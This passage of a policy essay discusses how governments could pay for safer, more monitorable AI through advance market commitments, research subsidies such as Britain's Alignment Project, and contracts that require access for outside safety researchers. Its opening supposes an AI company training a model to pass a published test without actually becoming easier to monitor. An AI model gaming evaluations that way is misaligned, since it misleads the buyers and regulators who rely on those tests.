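The buyer has to define success in advance, which is harder for AI than for vaccines. Health regulators know how to test whether a vaccine works, but an AI company could train its model to pass the published test without making it any easier to monitor in real use. The buyer could keep part of the test secret or delay some of the payment until the model had worked well for a year or two, but neither would fully solve the problem. Proposals of this kind are at an early stage. In a discussion of *How to start an advance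 market commitment (AMC)* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter mentioned a group that was thinking about a commitment for AI safety "credits," and asked for collaborators.

Getting a supplier to change every product would be expensive. In the supplier model, a design that drives away 5 percent of other customers leaves the supplier $1 billion a year worse off than if it had refused, even with the government's purchases. The government would have to pay at least $1 billion a year on top of the $0.5 billion it already spends. It would also have to forbid a separate government version, or the supplier could accept the money without changing its other products.

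It may be cheaper to pay for research that makes the safer design less costly. If research cut the loss of customers from 5 percent to 0.3 percent, a supplier that would have to spend $100 million on a separate version would do better to change every product, even without a subsidy. The National Research Council made a related argument for Ada, comparing programming languages to the special materials in weapons. The department routinely paid to develop those materials when they gave it an advantage and cost less than 0.1 percent of the price of the weapons.

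Britain already pays for some research of this kind through its Alignment Project, which started with £15 million, according to City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic*. The government offers researchers grants of up to £1 million and up to £5 million in computing from Amazon's cloud business, and private investors can fund companies that work on alignment. An article in Tech Policy Press recommends spending on alignment while politics blocks stricter rules. It predicts that a major accident or sudden job losses will change the politics within a few years, and that AI companies will plan for that.

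Some researchers told City AM that they doubted voluntary coalitions could keep up, especially since private companies control access to the most powerful systems. A government agency could help, even if its purchases are a small part of the market, by making access for outside safety researchers a condition of its contracts. Providing that access would cost a supplier much less than offering a slower model, so a buyer that accounts for 1 percent of the supplier's sales might get it.
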